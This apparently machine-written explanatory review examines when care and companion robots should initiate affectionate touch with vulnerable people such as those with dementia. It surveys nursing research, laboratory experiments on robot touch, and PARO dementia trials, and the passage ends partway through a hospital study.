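# How care and companion robots should decide whether to initiate affectionate touch with vulnerable people

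## Affectionate touch and who starts it

Care robots help people who are old, ill or disabled with daily tasks, such as fetching water or turning over in bed. Companion robots talk, sing, play games or lie in a lap to be stroked. Many robots do some of both, and several of those now used in homes, hospitals and care homes have arms. An arm that can hand over a cup can also pat a shoulder, so whoever builds or runs such a robot has to decide whether it may touch people to comfort them, and who may start the touch.

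Nurses decide many times a shift whether to touch a patient affectionately, and the usual terms for kinds of touch come from nursing research. *Affectionate touch* is contact that no physical task requires and that is meant to comfort someone or show warmth, such as putting a hand on the shoulder of a man who has just had bad news. Research papers often call it affective or expressive touch. *Instrumental touch* is contact that a task requires, such as holding an arm to wash it. *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013) took this distinction from Caris-Verhallen and colleagues, who had observed 165 encounters between nurses and patients. Affectionate touch occurred in 42% of the encounters and instrumental touch in 78%, so at least a fifth included both.

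Patients do not always welcome a nurse's affectionate touch either. Chen and colleagues also describe a study by McCann and McKenna of older people in a hospice, where 95.3% of the touches were instrumental. The patients felt uncomfortable when nurses touched their face, leg or shoulders, and were comfortable only with instrumental touches to the shoulder and arm. McCann and McKenna suspected that patients sometimes misread what the nurse was doing.

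Affectionate touch differs from practical touch in its purpose, which the movement alone doesn't show. Chen and colleagues had a robot run a towel-covered hand along people's forearms, using the same motion every time. The robot told some people it was cleaning them and others it was comforting them, and those told it was cleaning responded more favorably. The purpose of a robot's touch is whatever its designers or operators intended, so calling the touch affectionate describes what it is for and leaves open whether a machine can feel affection.

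### Three ways to begin, and an offer

Chen and colleagues also sort touch by who starts it. In *robot-initiated touch*, the robot makes the contact, such as by reaching over to pat someone's arm. In *person-initiated touch*, the person does, such as when a woman strokes PARO, a robot seal that care homes use with people who have dementia. In the remaining case, both move and nobody could say who began, as in a handshake.

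An *offer of touch* falls between touch the robot starts and touch the person starts. The robot shows that contact is available, then waits. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example. TIAGo Pro, a wheeled robot with two arms, drove up to an older person, extended its gripper, said "Please place your hand on my wrist" and stayed still until the person took hold. They then went down a hospital corridor together. The touch was for guidance, so it was closer to instrumental than affectionate, but the same sequence would work equally well for comfort.

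The robot's script also had no line for somebody who did not want contact. This did little harm in the experiment, because the 24 participants were healthy, had no cognitive impairment and had agreed beforehand to take part, and because an experimenter walking two metres behind was driving the robot. Nursing home residents may well decline. Leven and colleagues cite an earlier study by Piezzo and Suzuki in which three of four residents chose to walk beside a robot without contact rather than with a hand on its shoulder or shoulders.

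Offers of touch also differ in how easily a person can back out after accepting. Leven and colleagues tried three kinds of contact. Linking arms, which held the walker within a band of about 13 centimetres, got the lowest overall rating, 7.4 out of 10. Resting a forearm on the robot's arm left more than twice as much room and got 8.9. They attributed the difference to trust, but people may also like contact they can end by lifting an arm.

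Some offers of touch are closer to requests. Hyodol is a soft, talking doll in the shape of a small child, made for older South Koreans who live alone. The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reports that it spontaneously asks its owner to pat its head or hold its hand. Strictly speaking, the person initiates the contact that follows, since the doll does not reach for anyone. But its maker deliberately gave it a dependent character so that people who had spent their lives providing for a family would feel needed again. This makes its request harder to refuse than an outstretched hand.

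### Who is vulnerable to touch

For decisions about touch, a person is vulnerable if she is less able than most adults to refuse contact, stop it or understand what is touching her, or if she is more likely to be harmed by it. People with dementia are the largest such group that care robots meet. Young children, people with intellectual or communication disabilities, and anyone who is in acute distress or depends on a carer are also vulnerable, though for different reasons.

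Vulnerable people may find it difficult to refuse a robot's touch. A woman with dementia may have lost the words for it, or may have them only in a language that nobody on the ward speaks. Cameron McPherson, who runs a chain of care homes in Australia, says in MassRobotics' *Meet Abi, the bubble blowing startup robot bringing fun to senior homes* that residents with memory loss often go back to their first language. A young child is used to adults lifting, wiping and dressing him without asking. Someone with an intellectual disability may have learned over decades that going along with carers is the quickest way to be left in peace. Someone who speaks through a device may need half a minute to produce a "no", and by then the robot has already touched them. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, can leave a patient unable to push a hand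 away even though he knows exactly what he wants. People who depend on staff for meals and washing may also put up with touch because they don't want to seem ungrateful for the machine the staff have brought them.

Mistaking the robot for an animal, a child or a relative is mostly a problem for people with dementia and small children. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) reviews the research on this problem under the heading of deception. The Chinese company UBTECH (2026) plans to donate 100 humanoid robots this year that copy the face and voice of a particular person, as part of a programme for older adults living alone, children growing up apart from their parents and families in difficulty. If such a robot copied a confused woman's son and hugged her, she would think her son was hugging her, so even if she had agreed to the hug, it would be hard to say that she had agreed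 to be hugged by a robot.

Skin and bones become more fragile with age, so a squeeze that a student in a laboratory would hardly notice can injure a 90-year-old woman. The robot's weight is also a hazard. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, reports that humanoids that trip and fall endanger people with limited mobility.

People in any of these groups may have been abused in the past, with no visible sign of it. Someone who was once hurt by a relative or carer may experience a hand on the forearm as the start of more abuse, and may scream without being able to explain why. Having been hurt by people can also make a machine more welcome. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old Hyodol owner, told the reporters that nothing is harder at her age than being hurt by people, and that the doll never hurts her.

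A person's response to touch can change within a day. A resident who cheerfully shakes hands at ten in the morning may be terrified of the same hand at seven in the evening.

### The robots now in use

Care and companion robots fall roughly into those that wait to be touched and those with hands that can touch a person. Tsirka, Velentza and Fachantidis (2024), in *Touch in Human Social Robot Interaction*, reviewed 42 studies and found that builders favoured soft coverings, especially fur, and animal shapes, with a smaller number of humanoids. Some robots don't fit neatly into either group. One in the review, meant for children with autism, is a small humanoid in a koala costume that responds to the child's touches in ways that a therapist or carer has set.

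Robots that respond to touch but don't initiate it have been used in care for years and are more common than those that do. They can startle or mislead people, but they cannot grab anyone. PARO is the best known, and Hyodol may be the most numerous, with about 14,500 in South Korean private homes and nursing homes by the company's count. The city of Gumi has lent Hyodol robots to people with mild dementia, and Asia Business Daily's *Gumi Dementia Safety Center Provides AI Care Robot 'Hyodol' Service* describes sensors that trigger a response when someone touches the doll's head, ears or hands.

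Humanoid robots with arms are newer, and what they do in practice falls well short of what is promised. Abi, a brightly coloured robot about four feet tall from the company Andromeda Robotics, is the most clearly designed for affection. An early report, IoT World Today's *Chat GPT-Enabled Companion Robot Being Tested at Aged Care Facility*, said it could give hugs "on demand". By April 2026 the care provider mecwacare had 22 of them in its homes in the Australian state of Victoria, roughly one for every 70 residents. mecwacare's announcement, *Australia's largest rollout of humanoid companion robots transforms aged care* (2026), lists conversation, songs, dancing and "calming interactions", but not hugs. It also reports that 74% of staff had seen less agitation among residents, but this is weak evidence because it comes from Andromeda's own survey of carers.

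In an account carried by MassRobotics, a reporter met Abi, which blew bubbles from a cylinder in place of its left hand and danced to a script. Staff manage the robot through an app. *Mecwacare expands Genesis Abi robot rollout for aged care homes* (Watson, 2025) mentions an autonomous mode, but Andromeda itself describes semi-autonomy as a goal. McPherson says his homes do not impose Abi on residents who are uneasy with it, so for now people make the judgments that a touch policy (the rule by which a robot chooses whether to touch) would have to make. In California, where nursing researchers began following up to 25 residents of a memory-care unit for a year, UC Davis (2026) published a photograph of person-initiated touch, in which an older adult reaches out to touch Abi, which has arms of its own.

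Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre robot with two arms, has been tested with ALS patients at the Maugeri hospital in Milan since April 2026. Its designers present it as an aid to clinical staff, and its tasks include bringing water and guiding patients to treatment. The Star's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) has a picture of it shaking a patient's hand. An operator was controlling the robot remotely at the time, so a person had decided to shake hands. The hospital planned to let the robot work autonomously from July.

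UBTECH's U1 comes with the largest claims. The company says the robot can respond to hugs through its electronic skin, recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy, and can determine for itself when to step in (Cheng, 2026, *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*). UBTECH had taken more than 13,000 orders by the launch in June, but of the roughly 18,000 humanoids that manufacturers shipped worldwide in 2025, fewer than 0.8% (under 150 machines) went to private homes.

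Other robots use their arms for other work, or not at all. Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with one telescoping gripper, can hold a bottle while someone drinks through a straw. For Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with dementia in New Hampshire, it mainly gives reminders and leads exercises, and it asks him for a yes or no before starting the exercises. In Japan, a humanoid called cinnamon has been on trial in a care home since July 2026. It can patrol, but its makers have yet to develop its response to nurse calls, according to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). AIREC, a 330-pound Japanese prototype, has used instrumental touch that is much more forceful than a pat. It put one hand on a man's knee and another on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *AI robots might be the key to caring for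 Japan's elderly* (2025).

The reporting from 2026 describes vulnerable people stroking robots, and robots shaking hands under human control. It includes no case of a robot in routine care deciding by itself to caress someone who is upset. But companies are already selling machines by promising that kind of judgement.

### A resident crying in the evening

> Ruth is 84, has moderate dementia and lives in a care home. At seven in the evening she is sitting alone in the lounge, crying. The two carers on shift are busy in other rooms. A robot with two padded arms is a few metres away. It can stroke her forearm, hold out its hand, speak to her, fetch a carer or do nothing.

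The evening setting is realistic, since UC Davis describes evenings in memory care as a time of fewer staff and greater emotional need. A care home would want the robot there for the same reasons.

Each of the five options can go wrong in a different way. If the robot strokes Ruth when she doesn't want it to, it cannot undo the touch. If it holds out a hand, she can ignore it, provided she understands what it is, but she might take it out of politeness or because she thinks she has to. Speaking to her is gentler still, unless a machine's voice frightens her. Fetching a carer is safe for Ruth but takes the carer away from someone else. Doing nothing may be right for a person who wants to cry in private, but it may leave someone who is in pain without help for an hour.

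To choose well, the robot would need to know at least the following:

- **Why she is crying.** If her hip hurts or she needs the toilet, she needs a carer, and a soothing stroke might even delay one by making her quieter.
- **Whether she likes being touched**, by whom and where on her body, and whether she has ever accepted it from this robot.
- What she takes the robot to be. She may have known it this morning and not know it now.
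- **Whether she could stop it.** Can she pull her arm away or say no, in a language the robot recognises? Would it notice if she merely stiffened?
- The state of the arm itself, which may have a bruise, a dressing or skin like paper.
- **What has happened to her before**, including things that she has never told the staff.
- How long a carer would take to come, and what that carer would have to leave.
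- **What Ruth and the people close to her have already said about it.** She may have given or refused consent when she was better able to, and she may still have the capacity to decide this one thing for herself.
- How often the robot is wrong about any of the above.

Cameras and microphones can help with some of these. If the emotion recognition that UBTECH advertises worked as claimed, it would detect that Ruth is sad, but not whether she wants a hand on her arm. Her history and usual preferences have to come from people who know her, and someone has to give the robot that information before seven o'clock.

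## What laboratory studies show when a robot touches first

A robot that stroked Ruth's forearm to calm her would rely on the assumptions that a machine's touch can comfort a person and that she would take the stroke as comfort. Experimenters have tested both since about 2010, mostly by comparing volunteers whom a robot patted, stroked or held with volunteers it didn't touch. The touch made some people feel better, but others would have preferred not to be touched. People's beliefs about why the robot touched them seem to matter at least as much as how the touch felt.

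### Why slow stroking feels pleasant

Fast nerve fibres carry most of what people learn through their skin, such as where something is pressing and how rough it is. Hairy skin, like that of the forearm and back, also contains *C-tactile fibres*, whose signals travel at only about a metre a second. These fibres respond most strongly to light strokes of about 1 to 10 centimetres a second, roughly the speed of a caress. People also tend to find strokes at these speeds more pleasant than faster or slower ones, so many researchers infer that the fibres are partly why a caress feels good.

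If the effect of a stroke depends on its speed, robots should be good at stroking, because a motor can hold a speed more steadily than a hand can. In *Modulation of the post-auricular reflex in response to social and CT-optimal touch* (2025), a motor-driven belt with foam tips stroked volunteers' forearms at 3 or 18 centimetres a second. Two researchers practised from videos of the belt until they could do the same with an index finger.

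The evidence for the speed rule may be weaker than it looks. In *Stroking trajectory shapes velocity effects on pleasantness and other touch percepts*, Schirmer, Cham and colleagues point out that much of it comes from one device, the rotary tactile stimulator. The device sweeps along an arc, so its pressure changes during the stroke, and the faster it moves, the less time it spends on the skin. People who seemed to prefer slow strokes may partly have preferred longer contact. Volunteers also tend to like a still hand better than one that strokes too fast, so a robot with poor control of its speed would do better to keep its hand still.

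Speech can matter as well as the speed of the stroke. In an experiment by Sawabe and colleagues, *Robot touch with speech boosts positive emotions* (2022), an industrial robot arm with a heated pad stroked the backs of 31 Japanese volunteers, whose average age was 23, at about 5 centimetres a second. When the robot also spoke phrases taken from real carers, with the stroke unchanged, the volunteers felt more positive, their smile muscles were more active and they rated the robot as more human-like. The words may have made the stroke feel like care, or people may simply enjoy hearing a friendly sentence.

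*Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* (Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Nieda and colleagues with 37 students in Japan. The students received electric shocks to the forearm while a robot stroked it at 10 centimetres a second. They accepted stronger shocks when a recorded nurse-like voice accompanied the stroking than when there was no voice.

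### How much touch helps when no human gives it

Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest meta-analysis of how touch affects people's physical and mental health, *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis*. They pooled 137 studies that compared people who received touch with people who did not. Of these, 85 were on adults and older children. Most of the touch given to adults was massage.

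They expressed each benefit as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between the average outcome with touch and the average outcome without it, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), with a slight reduction for small samples. At a *g* of 0.5, the average person who received touch did better than about 69% of those who didn't. For adults, the results came out as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

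| Type of benefit | Touch from a person | Touch involving an object or robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical (pain, blood pressure, cortisol) | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.64) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.88) |
| Mental (anxiety, depression, mood) | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.73) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49) |

Touch without a human had about the same physical benefits as human touch, but noticeably smaller mental benefits. The mental benefits matter more for Ruth, because she is crying. An effect of 0.34 is still worth having if no person is there to comfort her.

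Only about 14 of the 85 adult studies used objects or robots, and Packheiser and colleagues grouped very different things together, so 0.34 can't be read as the effect of a robot's caress. Their list of studies includes experiments in which a robot touched people, one in which people stroked PARO, and one in which autistic people hugged a soft device while phoning a stranger. A person who strokes PARO decides when to start, where to put her hand and when to stop, but a person stroked by a robot decides these things only if the robot's designers arrange it.

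The doses also differ. In the adult studies, the median session lasted 20 minutes, the median number of sessions was four, and very few treatments took less than five minutes. A robot's pat on the hand takes a few seconds. These figures don't show whether touch that brief has any effect, even from a human.

Packheiser and colleagues suspected that people get less mental benefit from a machine's touch because it lacks skin contact. When they compared studies of touch between people, the benefit was 0.41 greater with skin contact than without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Adults benefited about as much from the touch of a health professional (0.50) as from that of a partner, relative or friend (0.51). This is mildly encouraging for robots, which also start out as strangers, though people are much more familiar with nurses than with robots.

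The part of the body mattered too. Touch on the arm did less for mental health than for physical health, which is a problem for robots because they mostly touch people there. Touch on the head worked best, but the hospice patients McCann and McKenna observed disliked even a nurse's hand on their face.

These numbers are all probably somewhat too high. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and people always know whether someone is touching them, so expectation may account for part of the benefit. The gap between 0.34 and 0.58 is only modestly significant (p = 0.022), and Packheiser and colleagues warn that, because they ran so many comparisons, some results like this one may be false positives. However, people with a medical condition gained more mentally than healthy people did (0.63 against 0.37), so an experiment on healthy students may underestimate what touch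 could do for a patient.

### The same stroke with two explanations

The arm-wiping experiment by Chen and colleagues remains the clearest test of how people interpret a robot's touch. Fifty-six Georgia Tech students, aged 18 to 29 and mostly in engineering, each lay on a hospital bed next to Cody, a human-sized wheeled robot with two arms. The experimenters told them that the robot would mimic nursing tasks by gesturing, but did not mention that it would touch them.

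Cody took about seven seconds to lower its hand onto the forearm. It then moved the hand 14 centimetres one way and back, at about 4 centimetres a second, with roughly the force of a 250-gram weight. C-tactile fibres respond well to stroking at that speed. Cody used the same speed for every student, so the fibres cannot explain why some liked the touch and others didn't.

The robot told the students it was supposed to comfort, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." Of the 28 students who heard these words, 10 agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with 1 of the 28 in the cleaning group. Students rated the cleaning as slightly necessary (4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7) and the comforting as slightly unnecessary (2.9). They enjoyed the comforting less and were less willing to have it repeated, although the statistical evidence for these two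 differences was weaker.

The touch meant to comfort people also didn't reassure them much. When asked whether they had felt reassured during the touch, students who heard the comforting words averaged 3.5, slightly on the disagree side of neutral, and those in the cleaning group averaged 3.6.

Need probably explains much of this. Wiping someone's arm has an obvious purpose, even in an experiment where everyone knows the arm is clean. Comforting someone makes sense only if something is wrong, and these were healthy students lying on a bed. Telling such a person that everything will be all right may even make him wonder what is about to happen. One student found it odd that the robot was trying to comfort him, and another could imagine a robot doing tasks but not necessarily giving emotional support.

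Chen and colleagues thought that patients who needed washing might respond better to being cleaned by the robot than the students in their study had, but they could not predict whether people who needed comfort would respond better or worse to being comforted. A frightened person needs comfort more, but the touch could also frighten her further.

The robot and the setting may also have mattered. Chen and colleagues contrast their results with those of Nakagawa and colleagues (2011), who had a cute, child-sized robot wipe people's hands in Japan. Its touch made people work longer at a dull task and see the robot as friendlier. Those volunteers sat looking down at the robot on a table, while the Georgia Tech students lay looking up at a large metal one. Nakagawa's robot also began by asking people to take its hand, so they had already touched it by choice when it started wiping.

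After the questionnaire, the experimenters asked the students to lie down again for a repeat. All 56 let Cody touch them a second time, including 11 who had just reported that they would have preferred it not to touch them the first time. If the robot had treated compliance as a sign that the students wanted to be touched, it would have been wrong about a fifth of them, even though they were confident young adults with nothing to fear from the staff. The students' mood was also worse after the repeat, but this may have been because the second wipe was identical to the first and the session took about 45 minutes, with long waits and many questionnaires.

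### Speaking before touching

Chen and colleagues also varied when the robot spoke. Half of the students heard it before the touch, as a warning, and half heard it afterwards. The experimenters expected the warning to help, but students who heard the robot first were more aroused (meaning alert or agitated), were in a less positive mood and had a stronger preference for not being touched.

Part of the reason seems to be that the voice startled people. Cody had stood silent for two minutes and then suddenly spoke, in what one student called a "thundering voice". The students in the other group had a visual warning, because they watched the robot's arm come towards them for seven seconds. Skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, fits this account. It rose by a similar amount whether the robot first spoke or reached, and it rose again in every group when the robot's hand moved along the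 student's arm.

The experiment compared a robot that talked before touching with one that talked afterwards. Neither asked the students anything or gave them a chance to decline, so the result doesn't support the conclusion that a robot shouldn't ask before touching someone. In the cleaning version, the robot that talked first announced what it was going to do and did it. In the comforting version, its warning was the same sentence about everything being all right, with no mention of touch.

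Of the 28 students who received no warning, 11 wrote that they would have liked one. Later experiments with different robots also found more favourable responses to robots that spoke. *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021) mentions one in which the humanoid robot Pepper gave instrumental touch in a similar hospital set-up, and people felt safer and more comfortable when it announced the touch.

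Speech matters even more when a robot offers touch. In a Dutch experiment that Howcroft and colleagues describe, Pepper invited 50 students to shake hands, bump fists and hug. Holding out a hand or opening its arms failed to get people to touch it, apparently because the gestures alone weren't clear, even to young adults. People touched it far more often when it also put the invitation into words, such as "Let me shake your hand".

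These results suggest that a robot should start talking well before it moves, at a normal volume, name the touch it is about to make, and reach slowly enough for people to see the hand coming. None of these experiments tested whether people would like a touch better if the robot first asked and they could say no.

### Watching a robot touch somebody else

Several often-quoted results about robot touch come from studies in which no robot touched the participants. In *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022) showed 163 people in the United States, with an average age of about 30, videos of a robot caring for a 24-year-old man. In some videos, the robot either held his wrist to take his temperature or patted his arm because he was worried about his migraines. In others, it went through the same scene without touching him. The robot was either Nao, a small humanoid,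 or an earlier model of the one-armed Stretch.

Viewers rated the wrist-holding as much more appropriate than the pat (7.3 against 4.5 out of 9) and more natural (4.9 against 3.3). The scenes differed in more than the purpose of the touch, however. Before taking the temperature, the robot explained what it was going to do and asked the man to hold out his arm, but it gave the pat without asking. Some of the gap in appropriateness may therefore come from whether the robot asked first. This makes the study weaker confirmation of the Georgia Tech result than it appears, although people often cite the two together.

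Viewers also rated taking his temperature as better care than comforting him, 6.5 to 6.0. This comparison included the videos in which the robot touched nobody, so the difference may reflect views about what robots are for and have little to do with touch.

Touch did improve the robot's image a little. Viewers who saw it touch the patient rated it as warmer (4.5 against 4.2), more competent and less discomforting. Nearly all of the improvement came from Nao, whose touch raised its warmth rating from 4.2 to 4.9, while Stretch's ratings did not improve significantly. A plausible reason is that people find a pat from a small humanoid easier to interpret than one from a gripper on a pole.

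In an earlier online study, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) showed 332 people a video of a robot patting a worker on the back after something went wrong with a computer task. Howcroft and colleagues report that viewers found the robot fairer and more caring when it patted the worker. Even a critical remark ("What did you do?") seemed fairer with the pat than without it, though the pat doesn't make the criticism any more justified.

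Such studies are better evidence of how onlookers in a care home would react to a robot's touch than of how residents would. A daughter who sees a robot pat her mother's arm may think well of the robot regardless of how her mother feels.

### Touch during a frightening film

In the experiments closest to Ruth's situation, researchers put people under stress and have a robot try to calm them. Willemse, Toet and van Erp (2017) showed scary films to 39 Dutch adults while a Nao robot said soothing things. For 20 of them, the robot also put its hand on their shoulder. According to Howcroft and colleagues, the touch made no clear difference to the viewers' bodily responses, their feelings or their view of the robot. The experimenters blamed the hand, which was hard plastic at room temperature (about 20 °C, compared with about 32 °C for human skin).

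Willemse and van Erp (2018) tried again with 67 people aged 18 to 78. Before the film, half of them had a friendly scripted conversation with the robot to form a bond with it, while the rest only got to know what it looked like and how it moved. The robot then touched some people in each group. This time, the people it touched had lower heart rates than those who only heard it speak, and they felt closer to it. The conversation did not increase either effect.

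It is sensible to let people get used to a robot before it touches them, though the second experiment doesn't show that this is necessary. Howcroft and colleagues report it as the likely reason the experiment succeeded, but everyone in it had some introduction to the robot, so nobody tested what would have happened without one. The second group was also larger and on average twelve years older than the first.

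Chance could explain the difference between the results just as well. If a robot's touch has an effect of 0.34, the figure Packheiser and colleagues give for the mental benefits of objects and robots, an experiment with 39 people would detect it less than one time in five, and one with 67 people a little more than one time in four. Experimenters would need about 270 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and no experiment in which a robot physically touched the volunteers has come close to that number. A null result and a positive result from groups of 39 and 67 people are compatible with each other, and both are compatible with an effect of zero.

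Warming the robot's hand may not be a simple fix either. Nie, Park, Marin and Sundar (2012) had people watch a horror film with a small humanoid that asked some of them to hold its hand, which was either cold or heated. According to Hoffmann and Krämer, people who held the warm hand felt more friendship towards the robot and trusted it more, but were also more afraid of it than people who held no hand. Perhaps a warm hand makes the robot seem too much like a person. If a robot is supposed to calm someone, it matters a lot which of these feelings is stronger, and that may well differ for someone who isn't sure that it is a robot.

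### Touch during a conversation about worries

*Humanoid Robot Touch May Influence Mood and Emotional Expression* (Nandi, 2026) describes a trial similar to what a companion robot might do. Thirty people in Japan talked about their personal worries for 20 minutes with RoBoHoN, a humanoid robot that is also a phone. The robot stroked the hands of 16 of them during the conversation, and the other 14 had the same conversation without touch. The experimenters closely followed research on C-tactile fibres. They put velvet on the robot's hand, had it stroke at about 6 centimetres a second, and ran a pilot test to check that the touch felt pleasant.

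The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure, including mood, distress about the worry, self-compassion and rapport with the robot. Within the touched group, negative moods fell during the session and people used more emotional words. The fall in negative moods is weak evidence that the stroking helped, because people often feel better after talking about a problem for 20 minutes. Only the comparison with the untouched group could show an effect of the stroking.

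However, the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. With groups of 16 and 14, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, three times the 0.34 above. The stroking may therefore have helped a little, done nothing, or made matters slightly worse.

A Chinese experiment with a similar set-up had a clearer result. Howcroft and colleagues describe how 30 students talked with Pepper about stress at work and in their studies. In some conversations, the robot lowered its hand onto theirs. Touch made the students feel more attached to Pepper, partly because the robot seemed more empathetic. Touch also made them more willing to disclose personal things, but only when Pepper spoke in a human-like voice.

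People tell a robot more when it holds their hand, which is probably good for a lonely person if the robot is trustworthy. But a robot in a care home may record what residents say, and its operator may have its own reasons for wanting them to talk. People might later regret telling the robot things they would not have said if it hadn't held their hand.

### Touch makes people more likely to say yes

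Psychologists have known for decades that a light touch makes people more agreeable. Crusco and Wetzel (1984) found that waitresses got bigger tips when they briefly touched customers on the hand or shoulder while giving them their change, an effect the researchers named the Midas touch. In other experiments, people who received a touch were more willing to sign a petition, lend a coin or look after a stranger's dog.

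Hoffmann and Krämer tested how people respond when a robot touches them. They had 48 students in Germany talk to the robot Nao about their studies, as if to a counsellor. Nao patted some students' hands three times and only moved its hand with the others, according to Science Focus' *Future counsellor robots could comfort humans with a simple pat*. During the conversation, it also suggested a particular course. The students it had patted went along with the suggestion significantly more often and reported feeling better.

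The students did not rate the robot or the conversation any more highly, though, so the pat seems to have changed what they did without changing what they thought of the robot. This makes the effect on compliance more troubling. If they had followed the robot's advice because the pat made them like it more, they could at least have noticed that they liked it.

Not every experiment had this result. In the 2017 study with scary films, people whom Nao had touched were no more helpful or generous than people it had not touched. But Nakagawa's volunteers kept at a boring task for longer when the robot had wiped their hands, and the researchers planned to use the technique to encourage patients in rehabilitation. Many people would welcome that use, but a care home could use the same technique to get a resident to take a pill, go to bed early or stop asking for her daughter.

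A robot should ask permission before touching someone. If touch makes people more likely to agree, a yes given with the robot's hand already on a person's arm is less reliable than one given beforehand.

Facial expressions are not a reliable substitute for asking people whether they welcome a touch. Most of the students whom Nao patted smiled or laughed, and none pulled away, but they may have felt pleasure, embarrassment, or amusement at a half-metre plastic figure patting their hand. Photographs from the Georgia Tech experiment show people responding to the same wipe with expressions that Hoffmann and Krämer describe as ranging from amused to sceptical, surprised and even fearful.

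### The people in the experiments

Most of the volunteers were healthy, young and at a university. They had chosen to spend an hour with a robot and could have left. At Georgia Tech, two experimenters sat in the room with a button that would stop the machine. Almost none of the volunteers had dementia, and in the RoBoHoN trial the experimenters checked that nobody was going through a major depressive episode. These precautions are right for a first experiment, but they mean that the experiments provide the least evidence about the people for whom companies propose comforting robots.

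Relying on volunteers also biases the results. The Georgia Tech advertisements mentioned a robot, so people who dislike robots probably stayed away. People inclined to trust technology see less difference between humans and robots in comforting touch, according to *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch* (2024). If these people are also the ones who sign up, the experiments will overstate how well robots would be received in a nursing home, where the robot approaches people who didn't volunteer.

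Sick children are a partial exception. Huggable, a teddy bear robot for children's hospitals, responds when a child hugs it, and a hidden human operator speaks for it. In the first test, with two healthy and two ill children, the ill children treated it more tenderly than the healthy ones did. In a later hospital trial that Howcroft and colleagues mention, children were more cheerful and engaged with the robot than with an ordinary soft toy or a cartoon bear on a tablet, and they reported less pain. But with Huggable, the child usually does the hugging, and the operator decides what the bear does next.

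There is much less laboratory evidence on older people. The 67 people who watched scary films with Nao included some in their seventies, but their average age was 48. Japanese researchers designed a small plush lion to accompany older adults on walks and errands. It sits on a cuff around the upper arm and shows affection by warming and gently squeezing the wearer. However, the 26 volunteers who tested it in a laboratory were all 25 or younger.

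## Robots and touch in dementia-care trials

People with dementia are almost absent from the experiments in which robots touch people, but researchers have often given them robots to hold. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* pools 20 randomised trials of 1,672 people with dementia. Sixteen of the trials used PARO, the robot seal, which cannot reach for anyone. Trials like these show what happens when a person with dementia touches a robot, but a robot deciding whether to stroke someone's arm needs evidence of what happens when the robot does the touching.

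### How PARO works and who touches it

PARO is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal. It is 57 centimetres long and weighs about as much as a newborn child. It moves its head and flippers, blinks and makes seal noises, but it cannot crawl. According to *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021), it has sensors for touch, sight, sound and posture. The software treats stroking as a reward and hitting as a punishment, so PARO should learn to repeat whatever it did just before the stroking. Although it adapts to people's touch, it never has to decide whether to touch them.

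In a typical session, a carer or researcher puts PARO, a 2.5-kilogram robotic seal, on a table or in a resident's lap, and the resident strokes it, cuddles it or ignores it. Putting the robot in a resident's lap is arguably a touch too, but a human starts it and can see how the resident reacts.

Takayanagi, Kirita and Shibata (2014), in *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia*, filmed 30 residents of a Japanese care facility with PARO and, months apart, with a stuffed toy lion. In the PARO sessions, 72% of people cuddled the robot. Residents talked more to PARO than to the lion and looked happier with it, whether their dementia was mild or severe. But those with mild or moderate dementia touched and stroked the lion more, apparently to get a reaction from it. They also looked disgusted or afraid more often with the lion, though this was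 rare with both.

How often someone strokes an object is therefore a poor measure of how much she likes it. A robot that treated stroking as a sign of affection would misread people who were only trying to make it respond. The comparison has weaknesses, since the researchers did not vary the order in which residents met the two toys, and Shibata developed PARO.

### PARO against a switched-off PARO

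Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) ran the largest of the trials, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, with 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. They assigned whole homes at random so that residents in one group would not come across the other group's toy. Nine homes received PARO, ten received a PARO with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued their usual care. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed each resident the seal with the same short introduction, left for 15 minutes and returned to collect it.

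The switched-off PARO seal was as soft and heavy as the working one, and the same visitor brought it, so any difference between the two groups should come from the working seal's movements, sounds and responses. Residents with the working seal looked at it considerably more (an effect size of 0.61) and talked to it somewhat more (0.29) than residents with the switched-off one, but they did not show significantly more pleasure or less agitation.

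Compared with residents in usual care, residents with PARO showed slightly more pleasure (0.20) and slightly less agitation (0.12) on video. Nobody brought the usual-care group anything to hold, so the visit and the soft object could account for much of the difference. Care staff's ratings of each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks did not differ between the groups. If PARO calmed people, the effect apparently didn't last long enough to change these ratings.

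The result is mildly discouraging for robots with arms. PARO differs from a cushion in its ability to respond, and it held people's attention but didn't clearly make them feel better than a cushion would. The comfort may come from holding something soft, which doesn't require a robot to do anything.

### An hour with PARO in hospital

*PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults* (Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues, 2023) compared PARO with human company in 87 patients who had dementia, delirium (sudden confusion, often brought on by illness) or both. Forty-five patients had two one-hour sessions with PARO, and the other 42 spent time with a research assistant.

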